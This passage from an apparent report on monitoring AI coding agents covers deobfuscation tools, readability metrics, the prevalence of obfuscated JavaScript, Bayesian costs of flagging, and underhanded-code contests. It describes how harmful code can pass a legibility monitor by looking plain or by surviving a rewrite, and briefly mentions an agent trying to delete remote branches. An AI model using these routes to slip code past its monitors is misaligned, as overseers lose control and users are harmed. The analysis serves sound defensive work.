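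If those assumptions hold, some obfuscated programs will hide details of their construction from any monitor, however capable. But the known constructions are far too slow for everyday software, and a monitor could still run such a program and observe what it does. The obfuscators in common use offer no comparable guarantee. Whether a practical check works therefore depends on which of those obfuscators was used and what the check does when it cannot undo the obfuscation. An execution check could send even a perfectly obfuscated program back for a rewrite.

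### How CASCADE recovers hidden text

In *CASCADE*, Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2026) describe the system Google uses to help detect malicious JavaScript on its platforms. The system deals with only one tool, Obfuscator.IO, which they say is the most popular among malware developers, and only one of its techniques, hiding text.

Obfuscator.IO moves a program's strings into a table and replaces each one with a call such as `getString(438)`, except that the real function names are meaningless. When the program starts, it rotates the table until a calculation gives the right result, so a reader can't look up a string without first working out how far the table has moved. One function holds the table, another rotates it and a third fetches strings from it.

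CASCADE first filters out scripts that show no sign of Obfuscator.IO. It divides each remaining script into numbered statements and prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to identify which ones contain the three functions. The prompt includes descriptions and examples, and Gemini returns only the statement numbers. The three functions always depend on one another in the same way, so CASCADE can check the result against that pattern and discard it if it doesn't match.

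CASCADE then loads those functions into a sandboxed JavaScript engine and runs them. Once the table has rotated into place, the fetching function returns the correct text for any number.

The last step uses a compiler framework called JSIR, which finds which values in the program are fixed. Where it finds a call to the fetching function with a known number, it runs the call in the sandbox and replaces it with the text returned. It can also resolve indirect calls. Suppose the program contains `x(439, 101)`, and `x` ignores its second number, subtracts 1 from the first and passes the result to the fetching function. JSIR reduces this to `getString(438)` and then to the text.

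Jiang and colleagues tested the system on nearly 12,000 synthetic files, made by obfuscating about 3,000 ordinary scripts at four settings. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, correctly identified the functions in 99.56% of the files for which it gave an answer. It gave no answer for 85 files, mostly because they were too long. Counting those as failures, it was correct for 98.8% of all files and 96.3% of those at the heaviest setting. In a test of the later steps, CASCADE processed 98.9% of files without crashing or exceeding a one-minute limit, and it recovered an average of 945 pieces of text per file. These figures don't measure how often the recovered text was correct.

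The model picks out three functions but never writes the final program. Restoring one file can take hundreds of exact calculations, and a single slip can reverse a condition and change what the program does. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to restore a program that prints "world hello". Its reasoning contained the right phrase, but it answered "hello world", probably because that phrase is much more common. Such errors are also hard to catch, since no general procedure can confirm that two programs always behave alike. It is much easier to check whether the model has picked out the right three functions.

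Zhou and colleagues' tool, JSimplifier, divides the work in a similar way. Conventional analysis and sandboxed runs undo the obfuscation, and a language model only chooses new names at the end. A poor name can't change what the program does, although it may mislead a reader.

CASCADE does not yet undo flattened control flow or remove dead code. It also has to run part of a program that no one has approved yet, so a monitor that used this approach to check code before execution would need a secure sandbox.

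### Models that read obfuscated code directly

A monitor could also have a model read the obfuscated code without restoring it first. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Seven models translated small functions from four programming languages into Python, and the translations were tested to see whether they worked. Each model translated the original code, an obfuscated version, and its own attempt to restore that version.

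Two of the seven models were about 90% accurate on the obfuscated code. GPT-4.1 scored 90.0%, down from 92.9% on the originals, and Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 90.5%, up from 88.3%. The other five scored between 15% and 73% on the obfuscated code.

Six of the seven models did worse when they restored the code first. GPT-4.1's score, for instance, fell to 86.8%. Restoration fixed about 70% of the translations that obfuscation had spoiled and broke about 8% of those that had worked, but far more had worked to begin with, so it broke more than it fixed. In one example from the study, restoration made a loop that adds up a list stop one item early.

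Wen and colleagues used relatively mild forms of obfuscation: renaming, dead branches, the removal of layout and comments, and a method designed to confuse models. They did not flatten control flow or encode text. The functions were based on HumanEval, a public set of exercises that the models may have seen in training. One model scored 13 points higher on the obfuscated code than on the originals, which suggests that the scores reflect more than comprehension.

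Rong and colleagues did include flattening. They asked four small open models to judge whether statements about a program's output were true. Obfuscation reduced accuracy by about 6 to 12 percentage points, and the lowest score was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering the models' attention towards the lines that affected the output recovered much of the lost accuracy, so distraction probably caused part of the drop.

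Compiled programs are harder to read because compilation has already removed most of the names and structure. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models on obfuscated ones. A decompiler translated the machine code into C-like code, which the models then tried to rewrite to resemble the unobfuscated version. With six obfuscation techniques applied at once, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58.30% for a small model trained for the task. The C-like code cannot run, so these scores measure similarity, not the percentage of programs restored correctly.

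Some of the rewrites were worse than no rewrite. Code with false branches scored 71.0% before any rewriting and 69.4% after DeepSeek-R1 rewrote it. Yet by a standard estimate of reading effort, the rewrites were slightly simpler than unobfuscated code. A monitor that relied on them would have received clean, simple code that was a little less faithful to the real program than the obfuscated version.

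Specialised tools still have some advantages. On flattened code, a conventional tool built to reverse flattening scored 83% for restoring the original wording, while the best model scored 49%. But the conventional tools in the study couldn't handle combinations of obfuscation techniques.

### Results on newer models

The newest models in those studies were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which was more than a year old by late 2026. Evidence on later models comes mostly from reverse-engineering puzzles, in which an agent receives a compiled program without its source code and has to work out something like the password it accepts.

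In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave agents five minutes for each of 12 such puzzles, some of which used opaque predicates, encrypted data or a tiny interpreter with its own instructions. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and Kimi K2 five. The puzzles were short, with at most 54 lines of source code each. Of eight existing public puzzles, the same models solved only three, two and one respectively. Layers of obfuscation also made a difference in Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 8 of 20 versions of one puzzle but none of the seven most heavily obfuscated.

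More time may not help agents much. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked how far nine Claude and GPT-5 models got on 88 puzzles. On the hard ones, agents typically mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what the program did. A larger budget or more reasoning effort rarely fixed this.

The strongest models can match top human analysts on small programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) found this for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on two compact programs, neither of which they describe as obfuscated. These agents kept large parts of a program in their context, the text a model can consider at one time, which is difficult with large software. Between 1.9% and 39.1% of real programs, depending on the type, would not fit even in a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Obfuscation can also make programs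 much larger. At Obfuscator.IO's heaviest setting, the median script in Google's test set grew from 2.2 to 125.8 kilobytes.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. There is also less evidence on obfuscated programs than on other programs. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), many studies of compiled code exclude obfuscated programs because they are difficult for models.

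### When the monitor can read what a person cannot

A capable model can now follow some code that most people can't, at least if the code is short and lightly obfuscated. If the monitor is such a model, it could approve any code it can follow, which would reduce false alarms. But it might still miss harmful code. These tests mostly measure whether a model can work out what a program does when asked, and don't measure whether it would notice one unwanted action among hundreds of irrelevant lines.

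The user would also have to rely on the model's reading of the code, with no easy way to check it. In Claude Code, a person takes over after repeated refusals and might be looking at something like the flattened function. A restored version would help only if it did the same thing as the original. There is fairly good reason to expect this when a compiler has made the changes, as in CASCADE, but much less when a model has rewritten the program freely.

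One way around this is to run the restored version and discard the original. A mistake in the restoration would then be an ordinary bug, which testing might catch. Any hidden behaviour that the restoration left out would never run, and the person would have a better chance of seeing any that remained.

When an agent has just written obfuscated code, asking it for a plain version is usually simpler than undoing the obfuscation. A malware analyst can't ask the author for one, and neither can a monitor when an agent installs a package that someone else wrote, so deobfuscation is likely to matter most for outside code. It still has some use when the agent is the author, because the monitor can deobfuscate the version it refused and compare it with the rewrite. If the two do different things, the monitor should tell the user before either runs.

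## How often unusual code is harmless

A monitor that refuses code it cannot follow treats unreadability as a sign of danger. The reliability of this sign depends on how often harmless programs are also hard to read and how rare harmful programs are. Measuring it requires a way to recognise unreadable code without having a person read all of it. Software engineers have proposed scores for this since the 1970s.

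### Scoring the two bit counters

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. In a diagram with a point for each step and an arrow for each possible move between steps, the score is

*M* = *E* − *N* + 2

where *E* is the number of arrows and *N* the number of points. For most code this comes to one more than the number of decisions.

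The loop version of the bit counter has four points (the starting step, the test, the body of the loop and the end) and four arrows, so it scores 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The mask version has four steps in a row, joined by three arrows, so it scores 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, the lowest possible. A monitor that relied on this score would wrongly prefer the mask version. The score does better on flattened code. Flattening raises the binomial function's score from 3 to 8, using the usual shortcut of starting at one and adding one for every `if`, loop, `case` and `?`.

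Maurice Halstead's volume, from 1977, measures how much a reader has to take in. It is *T* × log₂ *D*, where *T* is the total number of operators, names and constants in a program and *D* is the number of different ones. Tools count slightly differently, but without brackets and punctuation, the loop has 19 symbols of 10 kinds and a volume of 63. The masks have 36 symbols of 16 kinds and a volume of 144, so volume ranks the two correctly. The copy of the mask version with the mistyped constant scores 147, so a fault that ruins the program hardly changes the score.

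To learn a score from people's opinions, Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had about 120 students rate 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, then trained a model to predict the ratings from features such as line length, loops, blank lines and comments. According to Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, the most important feature was the length of the longest line. The longest line is 28 characters in the loop and 47 in the masks, so a model of this kind would probably prefer the loop, though line length isn't a good reason to prefer it. The masks are hard because of their algorithmic complexity, and De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) point out in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* that Buse and Weimer chose snippets with little of it.

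The newest scores use a language model. The model goes through a program one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a measure of how surprising the code is:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Four tokens with a probability of 1/2 each give a perplexity of 2. If one of them has a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity rises to about 9.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers were slower and less accurate on code with higher perplexity than on lower-perplexity code that did the same thing.

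Perplexity might be too low for the masks. Programmers have copied that routine for decades, and a model trained on many copies may assign 0x33333333 a high probability. For the same reason, it might assign the mistyped digit a very low probability, so perplexity could reveal a fault that barely changes the other scores.

### How well the scores predict understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether 121 measures, including cyclomatic complexity, volume and the features from readability models, matched how well people understood code. They took 50 Java methods of about 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known projects and gave up to eight to each of 63 students and professional developers. Participants read each method for as long as they liked, then said whether they understood it. Those who said yes answered three questions about it with the code hidden.

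None of the measures predicted understanding well. The strongest correlation with any measure of understanding was about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the 73 measures left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 showed no meaningful correlation. Combining measures helped somewhat, but in a third of cases the best model still wrongly predicted whether a reader would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Most earlier studies had reached similar conclusions, according to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020).

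Part of the problem is that a score computed from code alone doesn't account for who is reading it. Results varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* also links weak correlations to large differences in skill and experience among the developers tested. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short lines, with clear names, that use a library to fetch a browser cookie. Any readability score would rate them highly, but a programmer who had never used the library wouldn't know whether the call could fail.

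The study suggests that a monitor shouldn't refuse a program because it scored 12 when the limit was 10. But the methods it examined were ordinary ones from respectable projects, so scores may still be useful for the easier job of telling ordinary code from heavily obfuscated code.

Perplexity has not proved a reliable measure of understandability either. Abdelsalam and colleagues had linked surprising tokens to confusion at particular points in a program. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, tested whether the perplexity of a whole program could measure how understandable it is. On the same 50 methods, the correlations with understanding were weak enough to be due to chance. They also examined 171 accepted code changes that reviewers had requested to make a program clearer. The older, less clear version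 had the higher perplexity only 47% of the time, about what chance would give. One reason is that a few extremely surprising tokens can dominate the total, and many of those are type names, constants or punctuation.

A model's prediction of how well people will understand code can be worse than a simple guess. De Silva and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict how many of the three questions an average reader would get right for each of those 50 methods. It scored 0.134 on a scale that runs to 1, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.629. But trained models beat simple guessing in 96.8% of the setups when they predicted which of two snippets readers had understood better.

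That is encouraging for rewrite requests, which give a monitor an old version and a new one to compare. But that study paired unrelated programs. Rong and colleagues used before-and-after pairs, which are closer to what a monitor would see, and perplexity failed on them. GPT-5.4 and a smaller model also picked the wrong answer about 66% to 77% of the time when readers felt surer about the snippet that had misled more of them.

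### Shorter code, fewer comments

Those studies used code written by people. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) looked at how well people understand code an agent has written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly, and half with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without being able to look at it.

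The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood much less of what they submitted. Among them, students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference.

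Comprehension was higher among agent users whose JavaScript had fewer lines, lower volume and a smaller share of comment lines. The result on comments complicates writing a legibility rule, because comments are the obvious remedy for something like an unexplained mask, and the 2005 US voting guidelines ask for them. Some students also praised the comments. One said they made it easy to see where to add features but were no substitute for reviewing the code.

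Balepur and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it covers only 27 agent users. The measures overlap, since a program with more lines usually has a higher volume. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if students who understood more asked for leaner code. The agent sometimes added features that nobody had requested, which would make a program both longer and harder to learn. Brevity alone doesn't guarantee legibility, since the masks take four lines and the loop takes five. Still, the study gives some reason not to reward agents for adding comments, which they can produce in any quantity.

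### How common transformed code is

It is much easier to detect that a tool has rewritten a program than to predict how well someone will understand it. Researchers have therefore been able to count minified and obfuscated code on a large scale, mainly in JavaScript on the web.

Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, trained a neural network to recognise minified and obfuscated code and ran it on 424,023 different scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites. About 38% of the scripts were transformed, nearly all by minification, and only 0.67% were obfuscated. Five experienced developers checked samples and mostly agreed with the network. It had missed some transformed scripts, so 38% is probably a little low.

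The researchers also ran the obfuscated scripts in a simulated browser to see what they did. A few hundred read cookies or details of the user's browser, which websites often do to track people. One called a precise timer 336,000 times, probably as part of an attack that infers secrets from how long operations take. Others seemed to provide ordinary functions, such as a standard way to compute checksums.

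In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues found that 89.4% of the top 10,000 sites carried at least one transformed script in September 2020. Of the individual scripts, 68.6% were transformed, compared with the 38% that Skolka and colleagues had found the year before. Moog and colleagues attribute the difference to their sample, because more popular sites minify more, and because Skolka and colleagues left out files over 40 kilobytes, which excludes most minified copies of popular libraries.

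Moog and colleagues examined three collections of malicious JavaScript from 2015 to 2017, in which 29%, 66% and 73% of the files were transformed. If the collection with 29% were typical, transformation would be weak evidence that a script is harmless, because ordinary web scripts are transformed more than twice as often. The three percentages are too low, since the detector missed many malicious files that had only scrambled names. But some of the malicious files did not hide their harmful logic.

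The kind of transformation distinguished malicious files from harmless ones better than whether a file had been transformed at all. Among transformed files, the detector assigned scrambled text an average probability of 17% to 21% in malicious files and under 3.3% in harmless ones.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found obfuscation in at least 25% of malicious JavaScript samples and on at least 0.5% of the 20,000 most popular websites (Black, 2022, *A New Approach to Blocking Malicious JavaScript*). According to ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated*, the 25% covers only files that matched one of five known packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and unpack it when it runs. Other obfuscated files weren't counted, so the true share of malicious samples is probably higher.

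| Source | What it counted | Transformed | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolka and colleagues | Scripts on the top 100,000 sites | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| Moog and colleagues | Scripts on the top 10,000 sites | 68.6% | 0.40% |
| Moog and colleagues | Files in the top 10,000 npm packages | 8.7% | 0.25% |
| Moog and colleagues | Malicious files, three collections | 29%, 66%, 73% | No separate figure |
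| Black | Malicious files | No figure | At least 25% |
| Black | The top 20,000 sites | No figure | At least 0.5% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A website counts if any of its scripts qualifies, so figures for sites are higher than figures for scripts. The malicious files include only those that somebody detected, and the researchers assumed that popular sites and packages were harmless. Google's figure of over 70% dates from before its ban on obfuscation and covers browser extensions, including some that broke its policies without being malicious.

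None of the samples consists of programs that AI agents wrote. The packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, come closest to what a coding agent handles, because agents install them. An agent that writes a script to run once has little reason to minify it. The web figures can illustrate the arithmetic, but a company deploying agents would need to measure its own rates.

### What a flag tells the monitor

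Suppose agents submit 10,000 programs, 10 of which are harmful, and a check flags 25% of harmful programs and 0.5% of harmless ones. These rates are from Akamai, and this example assumes they apply to single programs. On average, the check flags 2.5 of the harmful programs, misses the other 7.5, and flags about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of the flagged programs are therefore harmful.

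Bayes' rule gives the same result for any rates. If *h* is the share of programs that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful programs that the check flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, then

probability that a flagged program is harmful = *ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

With *h* = 0.001, *t* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.005, the probability that a flagged program is harmful is 4.8%. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes harm almost 50 times as likely, but most flagged programs are still harmless because harmful programs are so rare. The absence of a flag lowers the probability of harm only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.075%.

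The result changes a good deal with the rates:

| Harmful per 10,000 | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | False alarms | Catches | Flags that are right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 | 4.8% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 34% | 75 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.5% | 50 | 7 | 12% | 3 |
| 10 | 25% | 5% | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 7.5 |
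| 10 | 73% | 68.6% | 6,853 | 7.3 | 0.1% | 2.7 |

The last row shows a check that flags all transformed code, including minified code, using the highest malware figure from Moog and colleagues. Among the rows with ten harmful programs, this check catches the most, but it does so by flagging more than two-thirds of all programs. A flagged program is therefore hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

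A weak flag is more useful when combined with other evidence. Akamai's researchers recommended combining obfuscation with other signs, such as a recently registered domain. If a second sign were 20 times as common among harmful programs as among harmless ones, and unrelated to the first, about half the programs with both signs would be harmful. For an agent's code, the second sign might be contacting an unfamiliar server or accessing files outside the project.

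### When a flag justifies acting

A flag that is wrong 95% of the time may still be worth acting on if acting is cheap. Let *p* be the probability that a program is harmful, *C* the cost of acting on a harmless one, and *L* the loss that acting averts when the program is harmful. Acting on the program costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and letting it run costs *pL*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

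*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a harmful program does $1,000 of damage, and refusing a harmless one outright costs $100 because a developer has to do the work instead. The threshold above which refusing flagged programs saves money is then 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. In the first example, only 4.8% of flagged programs are harmful, so refusing them loses money. The 50 false alarms cost $5,000, and the 2.5 catches save $2,500.

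Asking for a rewrite might cost 5 cents of computing, which puts the threshold at 0.05 / 1,000.05, or 0.005%. The same 50 false alarms would then cost $2.50 in total, so the case for asking looks very strong.

The formula sets the threshold too low because it assumes that demanding a rewrite always averts the loss. In practice, the agent may return a clearer program that is just as harmful, and the monitor may approve it. The threshold of 0.005% is below the overall rate of harmful programs, 0.1%, so the monitor would apparently have to demand a rewrite of every program, however clear.

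Suppose a rewrite leads the monitor to stop a harmful program only one time in a hundred. The average loss averted per harmful program then falls from $1,000 to $10, and the threshold for requesting a rewrite rises to a 0.5% chance of harm. That chance is 4.8% for flagged programs and 0.075% for unflagged ones, so the monitor should request a rewrite only when a program is flagged.

A flag can change a decision only if the threshold falls between those two probabilities. If a harmful program could destroy $1 million of data and refusing a program costs $100, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the monitor would have to refuse every program, flagged or not. In practice, a company would reduce *L* by restricting what any program can reach or keeping better backups.

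The calculation simplifies in other ways. It uses a single figure for damage, although most harmful programs waste an afternoon and a few could ruin a business. It ignores the cost of running the monitor. It also assigns every false alarm the same cost, which is doubtful when a person handles the flags. Someone who sees 20 false alarms for each real one will probably start approving flagged programs by habit, and the testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands even without seeing that many false alarms. If a person stops only 13.6% of harmful programs, as in that trial, asking a person averts an average of $136 in damage instead of $1,000.

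### What an announced rule changes

The web figures cover people who had no particular reason to avoid transformed code. They minified their scripts because it made pages load faster and no one objected. A user can give an agent a reason to avoid it by stating in advance that the monitor will send back code it cannot follow. An agent with nothing to hide can usually write readable code with little extra effort, so less of the harmless code will be unreadable.

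Suppose the announcement removes nine in ten of the false alarms in the first example, leaving 5, while the harmful programs stay the same. A third of the flagged programs would then be harmful, which is well above the 9.1% threshold, so even refusing to run them outright would be worthwhile. Code that is still unreadable after the announcement is more suspicious, even though the check itself is no better.

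Whoever writes harmful code can follow the rule too. If they also comply nine times in ten, the proportion of correct flags goes back to 4.8%, and 9.75 of the 10 harmful programs pass. Announcing the rule makes a flag more informative only to the extent that honest authors comply more readily than dishonest ones. Someone who needs the disguise has to give it up or risk refusal, and may switch to harmful code that looks plain. Accidents don't fit this pattern. The agent that tried to delete branches on a remote server was trying to help, and it would have complied with a legibility rule without becoming easier to flag.

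A rewrite request works the same way on a single program. Suppose that 90% of the 50 harmless programs the check flagged come back in readable form, but only half of the 2.5 harmful ones do. Then 20% of the programs that are still unreadable are harmful. A monitor could reasonably ask for a rewrite after the first flag and refuse after the second, because the evidence is by then strong enough to justify refusal.

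A legibility requirement only works if agents can comply. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested repaired fewer rejected eBPF programs when they were not told why the programs had been rejected. Vague refusals would likewise leave many harmless programs unreadable, and a weak agent trying to comply would look like one that was hiding something.

The rule also has to reach the people or agents who write the code. Google could announce its ban to every developer of Chrome extensions because they all submit their work to the same store. A user cannot do that with npm package developers, who will go on minifying files for their own reasons. A minified file inside a package is therefore no more suspicious after the user announces the rule than it was before. A minified script deserves a closer look when an agent has just written it after being told not to minify code.

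## How people and models misread readable code

A monitor that rejects all code it cannot follow can still misjudge the code it accepts. Programming contests have produced short, tidy programs that do something their readers would object to. Experiments have measured how often programmers and models misread code when nobody was trying to fool them.

### Contests in underhanded code

In autumn 2004 Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V contest, in which entrants wrote vote-counting programs that looked fair but miscounted. It inspired Scott Craver, an electrical engineer at Binghamton University, to found the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015.

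Each year's rules combined an ordinary task with a hidden harm. In 2007 contestants wrote programs that encrypted files but left up to one in a hundred fairly easy to crack. The 2008 programs blacked out part of an image in a way that let someone recover it later. The 2009 programs routed airline luggage but sent a chosen bag to the wrong place.

An entry had to do both things and still pass a careful inspection of its source code. The judges preferred short programs, which leave less room to hide anything. They also wanted the fault to look like an honest mistake if anyone found it. This last criterion matters when code is checked before it runs, because a monitor can block code with such a fault, but catching the fault gives little evidence of whether the author intended it.

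The 2015 contest was set in a scenario where two countries dismantle nuclear warheads under each other's inspection. Contestants wrote the function that compares a warhead with a reference sample to confirm that it contains fissile material. Their version had to report fissile material in some warheads that had none, which would let a country hand over fakes and keep its real warheads. A monitor that checks code before execution is in a similar position to the inspectors. It has the source code and good reason to read it closely, but the author's goals may differ from its own.

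The better-known International Obfuscated C Code Contest has the opposite aim. Landon Curt Noll and Larry Bassel started it in 1984 after discussing badly written code they had to fix. Its entries are openly hard to read. Some form pictures on the page, and a 1998 winner fits a flight simulator into a small block of symbols. Readers can see at a glance that they cannot follow the code.

The two contests and the two bit counters fill most of a simple table:

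| | Does what its reader would accept | Does something its reader would not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Looks plain | The loop version of the bit counter | Entries to the Underhanded C Contest |
| Looks strange | The mask version; entries to the Obfuscated C contest | Malware disguised with an obfuscator |

A legibility rule refuses everything in the bottom row, honest or not, and accepts everything in the top row.

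The contests prove that underhanded code is possible, but they don't show how often a working reviewer would miss it or how often an AI agent would write it. The judges knew that every entry hid something, and contestants had a long time to perfect one small program, about three months in 2015. To measure how often reviewers miss such code, somebody would have to mix the entries with honest programs, give them to reviewers who did not know which were which, and count the misses.

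### Small patterns that confuse programmers

Two researchers searched the winning programs of the Obfuscated C contest for small patterns that seemed likely to confuse a reader, and picked out 19. *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) tested these patterns on 73 people. Each pattern had pairs of tiny programs that printed the same thing, one with the pattern and one without it. Participants worked out by hand what each program would print. A pattern counted as confusing if people gave significantly more wrong answers when it was present.

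Fifteen of the 19 patterns passed this test, and the researchers named them atoms of confusion. The weakest lowered the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points, and the strongest, a number in octal notation, lowered it by 60. In C, a leading zero means base eight, so a program that prints the number `013` displays 11. The same notation misled ChatGPT in the pilot study by van de Wetering and colleagues.

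*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted these 15 patterns in 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found one every 23 lines on average. A monitor that refused any program containing one would refuse most C programs of any substantial length. Following a style guide would not always help, because some allow the patterns. The GNU coding standards, for instance, discourage setting a variable inside an `if` condition but accept it inside a `while` condition, and Gopstein and colleagues measured large effects for both.

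Rewriting confusing code is more promising than refusing it. In a second experiment, 43 people tried to work out the output of four winning programs from the contest for confusing code, after the researchers had tidied the layout and replaced the names. Some participants got a program with its confusing patterns intact, and others got a version without them. With the clearer version, people were five times as likely to get the whole output right and gave up a quarter as often. The changes were mostly mechanical, such as adding brackets or splitting one statement into two, and an agent could easily make them on request. They would probably help less with ordinary programs, which aren't written to be confusing.

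The effect occurs in Java as well as C. Langhout (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, ran a similar test with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns tested, students were 2.7 to 56 times as likely to make a mistake when the pattern was present.

Predicting a program's output is an imperfect test of understanding. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked 14 programmers, from students to developers of a popular C++ library, to talk through eight snippets each. Some predicted the output correctly without understanding the code, and others made errors unrelated to the pattern under test. A monitor that uses output predictions to check whether a reader understands a program will therefore sometimes pass a reader who doesn't.

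The patterns to avoid may also depend on the reader. *Seeing Confusion Through a New Lens*, an eye-tracking study, found that people spent 38.6% less time on a part of the code when it showed the order of operations explicitly. The pilot study by van de Wetering and colleagues found no measurable effect on models from leaving the order implicit. A rule written for a model might reasonably leave this pattern out, but a person who took over from the model would then have a harder time.

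### Names that mislead

Readers seem to react to confusing patterns. Abdelsalam and colleagues matched a model's surprise with brain signals of a type that people also show when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way. A misleading name may not trigger this reaction, because it supports what the reader already believes.

Good names do help people understand code. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers looked for a fault in short pieces of code and found it about 14% faster when the variables had descriptive names. The advantage disappeared when the fault was a syntax error, which people can spot without understanding the program.

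In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson tested the effect of variable names taken from real software, whether good or bad. They gave nine professional developers six methods (short, self-contained routines) from widely used Java libraries, with the method names removed, and asked what each one did. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others first saw single letters in their place, gave an answer, and then saw the real names in two stages.

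The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. One of them reverses part of a list. Developers who had the names from the start understood it in 2.5 to 8 minutes, while those who began with letters instead needed 7 to 19.

The original names made two other methods harder to understand. One method replaces individual characters, for example every "a" with "x" and every "b" with "y". Two of the four developers who saw its original names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, concluded that it replaced one whole phrase with another. Everyone who began with single-letter names got it right. The other method shortens a text by cutting out its middle. One of its variables had a name that suggested a piece of text, but it held a number. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who began with single-letter names succeeded.

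The groups were too small to give a reliable error rate, and the developers who started with letters in place of names could change their answers as the names appeared. But Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen the methods because they had bad names, and noticed the problem only during the experiment. They also observed that developers who formed an early idea of what a method did struggled to drop it, even when other parts of the code contradicted it.

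`searchChars` is a descriptive English name, and no one wrote it to deceive anybody. It would fit a rule for readable names, like the one in the 2005 voting guidelines, more closely than the single letter would, even though the letter served readers better.

### How many flaws reviewers find

People in those experiments had to say what code does, but reviewers have the harder job of noticing what is wrong with it. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known ones. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding flaws. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist.

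The developers in that study knew they were looking for security flaws, but reviewers often focus on other things. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about how they review code. Most did not immediately mention security as a focus. In an online experiment, 146 people reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, then looked again after a prompt about the problem. The prompt helped, but many participants still did not find the flaw. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) describes similar results from real projects, where reviewers catch some kinds of security problem but are not very effective overall.

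Any check that covers only whether code is legible has a weakness, because a reviewer can truthfully say they follow the code without having thought about what could go wrong if it runs. Anthropic's trial is an extreme case, since testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands even though these needed hardly any deciphering.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested. Developers may ignore a correct warning or accept a pointless change, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers detect real problems. But they suggest that many of the agents' comments were not worth acting on.

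Over 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what the code was for and why the author had written it that way. A monitor that enforces legibility has to flag code it doesn't understand, which the agents in these projects rarely did. That may reflect their instructions more than their ability, in which case a different prompt could change it.

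Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. A reviewer that shares the author's misunderstanding is unlikely to notice it.

### Students and models on the same functions

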